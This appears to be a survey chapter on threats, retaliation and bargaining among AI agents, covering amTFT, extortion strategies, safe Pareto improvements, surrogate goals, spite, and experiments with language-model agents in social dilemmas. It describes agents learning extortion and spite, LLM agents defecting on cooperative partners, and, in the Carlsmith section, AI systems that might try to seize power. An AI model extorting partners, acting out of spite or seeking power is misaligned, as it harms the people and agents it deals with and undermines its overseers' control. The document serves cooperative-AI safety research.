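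An agent that adapts within a match can be influenced, which gives its partner a reason to shape its behaviour and also makes it exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, and with one training method it earned about 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point from full cooperation. When two of these extortioners then trained together, they moved towards cooperation, though some pairs trained with that same method later went back to defecting.

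### Rewards, false alarms and unfamiliar partners

Most of these designs depend on knowing what the partner wants. amTFT uses the partner's rewards to learn its cooperative policy and to calculate every debit. The agent that judges by results doesn't need them during a match, but it does during training. Advantage Alignment needs them too, so Duque and colleagues made both sides' values public in their negotiation game to keep the comparison with other learners fair. A real partner may have reason to hide its values. If Red could convince Blue that a stolen coin was worth only half a point to it, Blue would punish the theft about half as much. Maximising the sum of rewards is also only one idea of what cooperation means, and a partner may reasonably hold another. (Later work gives amTFT several fairness norms.)

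False alarms are another problem. In Coins, two amTFT agents earned 63 points each, while two pure cooperators earned 68. In risky Pong, amTFT agents did worse with each other than agents that judged by results. This is probably because noisy estimates made them punish harmless moves. Raising T reduces false alarms but lets a partner steal more before being punished. Lowering α makes each mistaken punishment milder but also weakens the response to deliberate theft.

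With more than two players, an agent may be unable to retaliate against the one that hurt it. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) considers cases where Ann can help only Bob, Bob can help only Carol, and Carol can help only Ann. If Carol stops helping, Ann can withhold help only from Bob, who has done nothing wrong. The paper's extension of amTFT tracks who could help whom and who is currently doing so, then looks for circles of cooperation that leave out defectors. It did better than selfish play in a four-player game, but the agents often misjudged who was cooperating.

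Partners unlike those in training may expose weaknesses that these tests did not reveal. The debit in amTFT measures only what the partner gains, so a partner that harms the agent without benefiting itself never triggers a punishment. An agent that judges by results would notice the damage, but Peysakhovich and Lerer offer no guarantee against a partner that aims only to destroy value. Foerster and colleagues found that a learner gains nothing by anticipating LOLA's own updates, but they left open whether an exploiter that searches more widely could succeed. Before relying on any of these agents, a developer should freeze it and train new exploiters against it, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did in Coins, but in the environment where the agent will be used.

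## Whether conditional cooperation amounts to a threat

TFT, amTFT and every other conditional cooperator withhold something from partners who defect. If "I cooperate only if you do" is a threat, a developer who wants an agent that never threatens anyone cannot build a reciprocator and is left with something like ALLC. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* uses the word this broadly, listing both refusing to trade with someone and beating them up as ways to carry out a threat. Whether this objection to conditional cooperation succeeds depends on the definition of a threat, and economists and philosophers define it differently.

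### Threats, warnings and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling defines a threat by the incentives of the person who makes it. A person makes a threat when she says she will do something if the other person acts in a certain way, although she would prefer not to do it when the time came. Nobody will believe her unless she has committed herself. If she would want to do it anyway, Schelling calls her statement a warning. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat. A warning can benefit both sides, because it gives the other person true information about what will happen.

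Promises are harder to define. Schelling tries several definitions and concludes that threats and promises are two aspects of one tactic, since a threat may not work without a promise. For example, a government can't make spies reveal themselves just by threatening relentless pursuit, but must also promise immunity to those who come forward. *Credible Commitments* adds that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, while a promise does so when it succeeds.

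Suppose Ann and Bob play a single donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, Bob moves first, and Ann has said that she will cooperate only if he does. She would rather defect whatever he does, so her statement combines a warning that she will answer defection with defection and a promise to return cooperation, and contains no threat by Schelling's definition.

Repetition changes this. Suppose δ is 0.9, Bob plays TFT, and he defects once by mistake. If Ann cooperates anyway, both cooperate from then on and she can expect 20 points. If she retaliates as TFT requires, they take turns defecting and she can expect about 11. She would prefer not to retaliate, so her policy is a threat to another TFT player. Against a committed defector, the same policy is only a warning, because she would lose a point every round by cooperating with him.

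Grim trigger is a warning too, at least between two players who both use it. Once either has defected, each expects the other to defect forever, so each does best by defecting forever as well. By Schelling's definition, then, the harsher strategy contains no threat, while the milder one does. The definition concerns incentives and was never meant as a moral test. He says that most of society's threats to prosecute crimes meet it, and few people want to abolish those.

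### Worse than what?

Philosophers usually ask whether a proposal would leave the other person worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces the modern debate to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. On his account, roughly, Ann coerces Bob if she credibly tells him she will make some action less attractive to him and he avoids it partly for that reason. If Bob takes the action anyway, Ann has only attempted coercion. An agent that plays TFT may not meet these conditions if it communicates only through its moves.

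Ordinary offers have the same form as threats. "Your money or your life" is robbery when a man in an alley says it, but it could be a drug company's offer of a life-saving treatment. One can tell them apart by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal. Someone who refuses a robber gets hurt, which is worse than walking home as usual, while someone who turns down a travel agent simply goes without a holiday, as he would have anyway.

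Nozick's baseline is the normal or expected course of events, and he noted that "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat one another. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

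Michael Gorr replied that if the recipient's preferences matter in these cases, they should matter in all of them. Customers would prefer free electricity, so on that view a utility that cuts off people who don't pay would be threatening them. Alan Wertheimer relies on entitlement instead. He holds that a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves people worse off than they ought to be, and that it coerces them only if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in.

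Harry Frankfurt thought the expected course of events was too unstable to serve as a baseline. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) illustrates this with a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, yet he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's "subtraction baseline" is how things would have gone without the merchant's involvement.

### Six policies compared

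The table applies the three baselines to a partner who does not comply. It assumes the two sides have usually cooperated.

| Policy | Worse than no interaction? | Worse than the usual course of events? | Worse than the partner is entitled to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | No | Yes | Only if the partner has a right to the help |
| Grim trigger | No | Yes, permanently | As for TFT, or if one mistake deserves a second chance |
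| amTFT that stops trading for a while | No | Yes, for a while | As for TFT |
| Extortion | No | Yes, if equal terms were usual | Only if the partner has a right to better terms |
| Costly punishment | Often | Yes, unless punishment is customary | Not if the rule is fair and the target broke it |
| Commitment to inflict harm | Yes | Yes, unless the harm is routine | Yes, unless the partner has forfeited protection from it |

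Withdrawal passes the first test in the donation game because when Ann stops cooperating, Bob gets 0, the same as if they had never met. But an algorithm that passes in one environment can fail in another. In the game Coins, an amTFT agent punishes its partner by taking the partner's coins, and the partner loses 2 points for each coin taken. The partner would do better alone on the grid, so amTFT does threaten harm in Coins.

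Extortion is the awkward case. Against the extortioner that takes three times its partner's gain, Bob averages 1 point a round if he refuses and 1.91 if he gives in. If refusing leaves him where he would have been without Ann, she has made him an offer, though a stingy one, much like the merchant's. To call it a threat, one has to say that Bob is entitled to more, perhaps the 3 points that each would get from full cooperation. (Schelling's definition also makes it a threat, for a different reason. While Bob holds out, Ann gets 1 point a round when she could settle for 3.)

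Whether costly punishment amounts to a threat depends on whether the free-rider's outcome is compared with what he would have had without the whole group or without the punisher alone. In the four-person public goods game, Dan free-rides and earns 44 tokens, and Ann then spends 5 tokens to reduce his earnings to 29. That is more than the 20 he would have had without the group, but less than the 36 he would have had if only Ann had been absent and Bob and Carol had still contributed.

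The objection that reciprocators make threats is strongest if threats are judged against the usual course of events. By that baseline, almost any response to defection is a threat once cooperation has become a habit. This also makes the baseline a poor guide for designers. A partner who has exploited an agent for years expects to continue, and the agent could never stop him without "threatening" him.

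Conditional cooperation is a threat when it withholds help that the partner, or someone who depends on the partner, is owed anyway. For example, a hospital's scheduling agent should not turn away another clinic's emergency patients because that clinic was slow to share its beds, since the patients have a right to treatment whatever the clinic did. A designer should make the agent provide this kind of help unconditionally.

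Mitchell Berman argues that threatening is wrong because the threatened act is wrong. On this view, an agent could harmlessly announce anything it has a right to do, including a permissible withdrawal of cooperation. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, considers this account incomplete. He compares a credible bluff, in which the speaker never intends to do the harm, with a deliberately false warning about harm from another source, and argues that the bluff is likely to be worse, and wrong in a different way. If he is right, a developer can't excuse an agent that threatens harm on the ground that it would never carry out the threat.

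### Who should be able to sanction?

Banning agents from retaliating would prevent useful sanctions as well as harmful ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of a course on cooperation among AI systems, argues that social norms cannot function unless agents can sanction those who break them. It also calls sanctioning a dual-use capability, because agents can use the same skill for coercion or extortion. The same concern applies to almost every ability to influence others, including shaping a partner's learning. Such abilities would be much more dangerous in a misaligned system, so the Foundation urges caution about advancing them before anyone has solved alignment.

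One way to distinguish fair retaliation from extortion is by what the agent demands. In the ultimatum game, someone who rejects any offer below half still allows the best outcome both players could fairly agree on. Someone who rejects anything below 90% is demanding more than a fair share, and on this view only that person is making a threat.

A player's moves alone don't show whether it is cooperating conditionally or making a threat. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems notes that rejecting an unfair split is equivalent to carrying out a threat in a one-shot threat game. In both cases, a player accepts a loss to impose one on the other player. Any moral difference therefore depends entirely on the standard of fairness, which the players may dispute. Suppose Ann and Bob have earned 100 points together and Ann did 60% of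 the work. She thinks shares should follow effort, and he thinks they should be equal. If she refuses anything below 60 and he refuses anything below 50, they get nothing, and each sees the other as the extortionist.

The agenda discusses a partial remedy, in which each side commits to carry out its threat only if the other rejects a particular split. If both use the same method to choose the split, neither has to carry anything out. But the agenda calls a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal brittle, since it fails if the two use different methods or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. It suggests committing to a bargaining procedure with several rounds of offers instead. (Another proposal is to refuse unfair offers only some of the time.)

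In the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, equal terms are the obvious standard of fairness. Real bargains are rarely symmetric, and a designer who builds one standard into an agent should expect it to meet agents that use a different one.

### Deterrence between humans and AI systems

Caution matters most where one side has designed the other. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith considers how people might give AI systems reasons not to seize power. He favours rewarding cooperation and is very wary of deterrence, meaning efforts to make failed attempts worse for the AI. He treats an action as a threat if the only or main reason for it is that the AI doesn't want it. Retraining a model after bad behaviour need not count as a threat, even if the model would rather avoid it, because retraining has another purpose.

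Carlsmith's argument against threatening AI systems is partly moral. The systems may have interests that matter, and people would be threatening beings they had created, perhaps without giving them a fair way to opt out. He thinks any punishment would at least have to meet the standards that apply to humans, such as proportionality and humane limits. His argument is also prudential. An agent that carries out a threat uses its power purely to make things worse for someone else, and Carlsmith thinks conflicts of this kind are basically the worst way the future could go wrong. He would therefore avoid being the first to introduce threats into the relationship, though he admits that the game theory gets complicated.

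By his test, a fine in the public goods game is a threat, because Ann gives up tokens only to influence Dan by hurting him. Refusing to help a committed defector is not a threat, because it saves her c whether or not he minds. Pausing trade with a partner who would cooperate tomorrow is an intermediate case. His argument is therefore strong against commitments to inflict harm but weak against withdrawing cooperation.

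The baseline problem also applies to rewards. If people pay an AI system for reporting its own misalignment, withholding the payment leaves it no worse off than before. But if people owe some AI systems decent treatment anyway, offering it only in return for cooperation would be a threat by the entitlement baseline. One of Carlsmith's examples avoids this by giving legal protections to all AI systems, cooperative or not.

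### What happens when people state their threats

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, tested whether threats change behaviour when nothing binds the speaker to carry them out. They had 294 people in Virginia play 20 rounds with changing partners. In one version, the first player could share, which gave her $7 and the second player $13, or grab, which gave her $17 and him $3. If she grabbed, he could accept or punish, and punishing left both with nothing. In half the sessions, he could send her a message of his choice before she chose.

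First players shared 41% of the time without messages and 58% with them. More than half the messages were threats to punish. In the simpler of the two games, first players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. When first players grabbed anyway, second players punished 43% of the time if they had threatened to and 18% if they had not.

Dufwenberg and colleagues explain this by anger. Someone who makes a threat and expects it to work counts on getting $13. If the other player grabs, the most he can get is $3, so he is frustrated by the difference of 10. In their model, accepting is then worth

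3 − θ × 10 × 17,

where θ measures how much his frustration makes him resent the other player's $17. Punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is above about 0.018. Had he expected her to grab, he would feel no frustration and would accept. Stating the threat can thus give the speaker a reason to carry it out, which turns it into something closer to Schelling's warning.

The players chose their own messages, so some of the difference in punishment may arise because people who were more willing to punish also made more threats. The evidence about first players is firmer because they reported their plans both before and after reading the message. Threats made them more likely to plan to share, but second players who had made a threat still left most grabs unpunished.

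Threats also helped people who were asking for a lot. Allowing messages raised sharing from 68% to 85% when sharing meant a split of $9 to $11, and from 8% to 25% when it meant $5 for the first player and $15 for the second. Overall, messages raised the pair's combined earnings by about $1, but the senders gained and the receivers lost. These results may not carry over to AI agents. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda, such agents lack evolved signals such as visible anger and would have to make their commitments believable in other ways.

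### Making a conditional policy less like a threat

A designer can keep reciprocity while avoiding most of what people object to in threats. The most important step is to make the agent respond by withdrawing its own help, without damaging anything the partner would have had on its own. This works less well if the partner depends on the agent. For example, a customer may freeze if their sole electricity supplier disconnects them, even though the supplier has only withdrawn a service.

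The response should also be in proportion to the offence. In the running example, withholding cooperation for one round is enough to deter a partner. Grim trigger takes away 18 points of expected future cooperation for the same offence, even if the partner defected by mistake.

Telling a partner in advance what will follow a defection meets one of Nozick's conditions for coercion. But it also lets the partner avoid a penalty it might otherwise discover only by suffering it. Notice is easiest to defend when it works as a warning, so the agent should state what it will do without exaggerating.

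Finally, the partner must be able to return to cooperation on terms no worse than before. Tit-for-tat (TFT) and approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) both allow this. An extortioner also lets its partner return, but only to the same unequal terms.

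## Accepting some exploitation to avoid conflict, from 2021

Even a measured response to defection fails if the partner doesn't think it has defected. Two agents willing to cooperate on fair terms can disagree about which terms are fair and end up punishing each other. Since 2021, researchers have asked how much an AI agent should concede to avoid such conflict, even if some partners then exploit it.

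### Two fair ways to cooperate

In a bargaining problem, several outcomes would benefit all the parties, but the parties prefer different ones. Suppose Ann and Bob can work together under plan A, which gives Ann 4 points and Bob 1, or plan B, which gives them 2 each. If they choose different plans, neither gets anything. Plan A has the higher total and plan B is more equal. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives Ann 3 and Bob 1.5 on average. This maximises the product of their average payoffs, which is another standard of fairness.

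In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) call a clash between such standards normative disagreement. They express each standard as a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how good they are for the players together. Some outcomes fail every impartial standard. For example, no impartial welfare function would choose a plan that gave the players 1 and 11 over one that gave them 15 and 10. In symmetric games, where the players could swap roles, a fair coin toss satisfies all of these standards. Asymmetric games like Ann and Bob's have no such obvious solution.

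Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents with LOLA and with a version of amTFT that can pursue any chosen welfare function, then matched agents from separate training runs. These agents usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and Coins. In two asymmetric bargaining games, those with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse.

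In the simpler game, two players each choose between two concerts and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Agents with different standards kept going to different concerts. amTFT responds only to defection, and it didn't count this as defection. The other game was a version of Coins in which the players have to collect the most valuable coins together, and one of them benefits more. A concern for equality can justify sometimes letting the player who benefits less take an extra coin alone. Some amTFT agents mistook moves like this for defection and punished them, although the partner was following an impartial standard.

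### Checking for a different norm before punishing

Stastny and colleagues' remedy, amTFT(W), gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions, W, instead of one. The agent starts with one of them and picks again from W if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only if it detects actual defection.

In the concert game, pairs of these agents came close to the best attainable payoffs whenever their sets shared at least one welfare function. Coordination failed only when the sets didn't overlap. In the Coins variant, even one flexible agent in a pair improved results significantly.

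Flexibility has a drawback, though. The table shows Ann's and Bob's average payoffs in the two-plan example after they have either settled on a plan or failed to agree. Two flexible players keep choosing at random until their choices match.

| | Bob is flexible | Bob insists on plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is flexible | 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| Ann insists on plan A | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

If Ann is flexible, Bob does better by insisting, and she ends up with plan B every time. If Bob insists, Ann does better by being flexible. This is a form of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Ann gains by insisting if the chance that Bob will insist is below one in three, and the same is true for Bob. If both think the other will probably give way, both insist and get nothing.

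Stastny and colleagues call this a tradeoff between exploitability and robustness, and argue that better engineering can't remove it. If plan B is an equilibrium and Ann's partner will never leave it, her best response is to go along. But if an agent adapts to every partner this way, each partner has a reason to insist on its own favorite plan.

### When giving way is worth it

Suppose Ann faces a demand. Yielding costs her L. If she resists, there is a probability r of a fight that costs her K, and otherwise the other side backs down and she loses nothing. Yielding is better when

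L < rK.

If yielding costs 5 points and a fight costs 100, she should yield when the chance of a fight is above 5%.

This calculation leaves out the possibility that a reputation for yielding attracts more demands. With a 10% chance of a fight, Ann loses 10 points on average each time she resists. She loses 5 each time she yields, so yielding is better only if it attracts fewer than twice as many demands. If she lost 10,000 points in a fight, yielding would be better as long as it attracted fewer than 200 times as many.

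Exploiters can also demand more each time, which weakens that apparent case for yielding whenever a fight would be catastrophic. If Ann is known to follow the rule, they can take up to just under rK from her without a fight. Since rK is 10 points in the milder case and 1,000 in the catastrophic one, she can lose more when the fight she fears is worse.

### Refusing unfair offers at random

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed a compromise for take-it-or-leave-it offers, as in the ultimatum game. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 10 points and Ann considers 5 fair. If Bob offers her 1, he would keep 9, so she accepts with a probability just under 5/9. Bob then averages slightly less than the 5 points he would get from a fair offer.

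| Bob's offer to Ann | Chance that she accepts, just under | Bob's average, just under | Ann's average, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always accepts | Exactly 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 |

Like generous TFT, this strategy tolerates as much as it can without making exploitation worthwhile. It also helps when the players honestly disagree about what is fair. In the earlier dispute over 100 points, where Ann claims 60 and Bob wants an equal split, Bob would accept her offer of 40 about five times in six instead of always refusing it.

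A one-in-six chance of failure would be alarming if failure meant war, but refusals can be much rarer if they also hurt the proposer. Suppose Bob would lose 100 points in a fight. An unfair offer that would give him 9 points is then not worthwhile if Ann refuses about 3.7% of the time. If he would lose 10,000, a refusal rate of 0.04% is enough. If both sides would lose the same amount in a fight, Ann's average loss from fighting stays below 4 points however destructive it is. But in the 10,000-point case, she must really be willing to accept about a one-in-2,500 chance of the worst outcome.

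The rule also requires Ann to know what each outcome is worth to Bob, and Bob to know her rule before he makes his demand. Repeated offers are another problem, because Bob averages about 7.2 points if he offers 1 and then offers 5 whenever she refuses. Ann can prevent this by rejecting every later offer, but then she loses good deals with partners who had an honest reason to improve their terms.

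### Should powerful AI systems give way?

The case for yielding is strongest when a fight could destroy far more than the two sides are fighting over. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. Both governments would probably have preferred complete surrender to a global nuclear war, yet they came close to starting one. The Center, a British charity that studies worst-case risks from AI, argues that making AI systems more intelligent or better aligned with their developers wouldn't necessarily prevent such failures, because intelligent agents can still disagree about what is fair.

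A developer could avoid conflict by building a system that accepts any agreement its counterpart proposes. The Center considers this unattractive because such a system would be very exploitable and much less competitive, so developers probably wouldn't deploy it. Any less accommodating system leaves some room for conflict. If developers keep and customers choose the agents that earn the most, firmer agents will tend to replace those that yield, unless conflicts are common enough to offset the gains from being firm.

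In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center, explains the incentive problem without relying on reputation or selection. In the model, two AI systems each choose a program to bargain for them. Before choosing, they can bind themselves in various ways and decide what to find out about each other. They then bargain, and if their demands are incompatible, each does what it said it would do, which may be to fight.

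Suppose Bob's AI can look up Ann's program before choosing its own, which would help it avoid a clash. DiGiovanni points out in *Taboo "equilibrium"* that Ann then has a reason to make her program demand more from any AI that looks, because such an AI is probably prepared to adapt. Bob's AI may therefore prefer to commit without looking. The same problem arises if Bob's AI promises to lower its demands whenever they clash with Ann's, since her program can demand more from any program that makes this promise.

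DiGiovanni claims only that advanced AI systems might fail to avoid such clashes, not that the clashes are inevitable or rational. The argument is more persuasive against a visible policy of yielding than against yielding in an emergency nobody anticipated. Once an opponent has irrevocably committed itself, fighting gains nothing unless it influences someone else. But powerful AI systems may be able to inspect each other's programs, so a willingness to yield in emergencies could be hard to hide.

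The Center suggests that developers try to settle these questions before deployment. Developers know less than their future systems will about which arrangement would favour whom, so they have less to argue over. They could agree on compatible bargaining rules or build one system together. Either way, they would still have to bargain over the details.

### Making conflict less destructive

Another approach leaves each side's demands alone and reduces the damage when those demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They don't need to agree on a fair split beforehand.

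*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this could work in Chicken. Ann and Bob agree to each secretly write down "dare" or "swerve", and to let the two notes determine what they actually do and who pays whom.

| What they write | Original payoffs (Ann, Bob) | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
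| Only Ann dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra points come from another move Bob can make, conceding, which gives Ann 8 points and him 0. He would never concede on his own because swerving always gives him more. Under the agreement, he concedes unless both have written "dare", and Ann gives him part of her 8 points in return. If both have written "dare", they draw lots and crash only five times in twelve.

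Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the relative incentives to dare or swerve stay the same. For example, in the equilibrium where both players choose at random, each dares one time in six with or without the agreement. So Ann and Bob can both accept the agreement even if each expects the other to swerve. The method assumes they can make binding commitments and will play the new game as they would have played the old one.

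Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 moves. Allowing payments made improvements much more common and larger. But players also tended to find it harder to agree on which one to adopt, since they could now argue over the payments.

A surrogate goal instead protects an agent's owner by redirecting threats toward something the owner doesn't care about. Suppose Ann threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI leaves a market. Bob can make his AI care as much about stopping Ann from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Ann can then threaten to burn the money, with the same chance of success, and Bob loses nothing if she carries out the threat.

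Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried this with language models in 101 scenarios. They wanted each model to give in to a threat to burn money exactly as often as it had given in to the matching ordinary threat. Simply instructing the model to do this worked poorly, while fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. A three-step method worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. It detected a money-burning threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and had the model answer the translation in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.

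The three-step method had fewer side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The experiments tested only how the target responds. In practice, Ann also has to believe that Bob's AI cares about burnt money, or she will threaten the advertisements as before.

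### Keeping protection from raising demands

If conflict becomes less harmful, agents may demand more. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), AI systems use programs that renegotiate. Each program makes its usual demand, and if the demands clash, they move to an outcome that is better for both sides than conflict. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, under certain conditions each side prefers to take part and does at least as well as if it had conceded. For example, if Ann and Bob each demand 60 of 100 points, each gets at least the 40 they would have got by conceding.

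That guarantee could encourage Bob to demand more, such as 90. One safeguard is for Ann's program to renegotiate only if Bob's program demands no more than it would have without renegotiation, so that he loses the protection if he raises his demand because of it. But Ann has to be able to verify what Bob's program would have done in that hypothetical case. An agent might also raise its demand from 50 to 60 with everyone because it expects most partners to renegotiate. Researchers disagree about whether a safe arrangement has to rule this out as well.

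DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda therefore includes tests of whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. Exceptions to human approval are also risky, and DiGiovanni suggests one only for adopting surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human.

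### Reducing spite while keeping deterrence

Spite makes this harder. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define it as valuing the frustration of others' preferences for its own sake, at least in some conditions. This includes vengefulness, but not punishment meant only to change behaviour.

In the earlier example, Ann loses 5 points if she yields and 100 if there is a fight. Suppose Bob would gain the 5 points she yields and would also lose 100 in a fight. If Ann values each point he loses at half a point to herself, yielding feels like a loss of 7.5 points and a fight like a loss of only 50. She now resists until the chance of a fight reaches 15%, instead of 5%.

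Training could produce spite if developers select whichever agent scores highest relative to the others, because harming rivals then works as well as doing better. A model may also copy vengeful behaviour from people. Spite can be useful to an agent, because others may give in to someone who seems willing to suffer losses in a fight. Training may also fail to remove excessive harshness. If agents learn to cooperate under the threat of grim trigger, they never carry out the punishment, so nothing in training corrects its harshness.

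Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents by their absolute scores, using fewer games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and removing spiteful examples from training data. They still want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour when this serves a purpose, so developers would need tests that distinguish deterrence from spite. (The Center on Long-Term Risk also studies how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models.)

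The main worry is that rivals will offer worse deals to an AI they consider less spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small because rivals may not know what shaped the AI's preferences, or may have already made their commitments. They also expect the work to matter most for AI systems that don't share human values, where a worse deal for the AI is less of a concern. But if AI systems can inspect one another, as many safe Pareto improvements require, rivals are less likely to be ignorant, because they could see that an AI has no taste for revenge. In a long relationship, the AI could still deter exploitation by withdrawing cooperation, which can be in its own interest. In a single encounter, it would need another believable reason to resist, such as a binding commitment to refuse a fixed share of unfair offers.

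## Language-model agents in games and markets, from 2023

Most of the agents described so far follow rules that somebody wrote or that they learned in one game. A language-model agent is more general. It runs on a model such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Meta's Llama, reads a description of the situation, and replies with a move. Nobody programs its response to a defection, so researchers have to find it by experiment. Early experiments suggested that some models cooperated too readily to protect themselves from exploitation. Newer models usually retaliate, but they also often defect on partners who have not defected.

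### Early models and short games

The first findings conflicted. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Elif Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 defected permanently after one bad encounter, much like grim trigger. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Nicoló Fontana and colleagues in which early models forgave more and retaliated less than people do.

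Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, found that cooperative players could die out when matches were short. They built a population of 24 from two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, every player met every other, then high scorers multiplied and low scorers died out. The models knew the chance that a match would end after each round. When that chance was 10%, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini cooperated in 88% of its moves and grew from two copies to three. When the chance was 75%, it cooperated in 96% of its moves and died out by the third phase. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced its cooperation from 85% in the long matches to 2% in the short ones, where it grew from two copies to sixteen.

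Retaliation would not have kept OpenAI's model from dying out. With Axelrod's payoffs, no strategy can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish partner unless δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2. Here δ was 1/4, and TFT, generous TFT and grim trigger died out as well. The model went wrong because it did not account for how soon the game would end. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the two models' average scores in the short games were close (2.17 and 2.21), so chance may have affected the extent of the defeat.

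### How models respond to each outcome

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. Watching matches would have shown only how each model treated the partners it happened to meet. They called the moves L and R to avoid familiar wording. They then worked out each model's strategy from its answers and checked whether it was a partner, like generous TFT, or a rival, like ALLD.

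In an endless match, all five models played partner strategies, which give an opponent no reason to defect. When the match had a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 still did so. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in every situation except just after its opponent had exploited it. An opponent that always defects therefore alternates between 5 points and 1 point, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, any chance of the match ending makes defecting slightly more profitable than cooperating. In a match that lasts 100 rounds on average, the defector earns about 301 points instead of 300, while Claude's score drops from 300 to about 50.

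Adding a single sentence changed the strategies completely. Four of the five models became unconditional cooperators when told "Be a saint", as did Claude and GPT-4o when told to accumulate many points without exploiting anyone. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defected almost always when told to maximise their own points, which is poor play in a long match. An operator could easily write either of the last two instructions without intending such an extreme result.

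Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested whether smaller models respond to unfair terms. Five models played 30-round matches against the extortionate and generous programs that Hilbe and colleagues had used with students. Three were reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. They cooperated 29 percentage points more with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, compared with a 34-point difference for the students. The other two, trained mainly to follow instructions, cooperated about equally with both kinds of program. One of these, Llama 3.1, was more likely to cooperate after its partner exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

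The reasoning models protected themselves better, but their matches with extortioners tended towards mutual defection. Jung and colleagues then reminded one of them, Qwen3, that the best move in a single round may not give the best total. Qwen3 cooperated more steadily with generous partners after that, and the gap between its cooperation with them and with extortioners widened from 53 points to 80. The same reminder did not help Llama.

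### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and two other social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. When they played only once, the newer models defected almost every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and earned the least.

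The first safeguard was repeated play with the same partner, at δ = 0.8. The second was reputation, where partners changed every round but each model could see its new partner's record. The third was a mediator that played for any model that delegated its decision, and the fourth was a contract with binding payments between the players.

The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 shows how a mediator can help. Suppose the mediator promises to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for anyone who delegates alone. If Bob delegates, Ann gets 2 points by delegating and 0 by defecting. If Bob defects on his own, she gets 0 either way, so delegating never exposes her to a loss.

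A contract can go further and make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets −1 + 2 = 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, since the two payments cancel. Any payment larger than c makes cooperating better in both cases.

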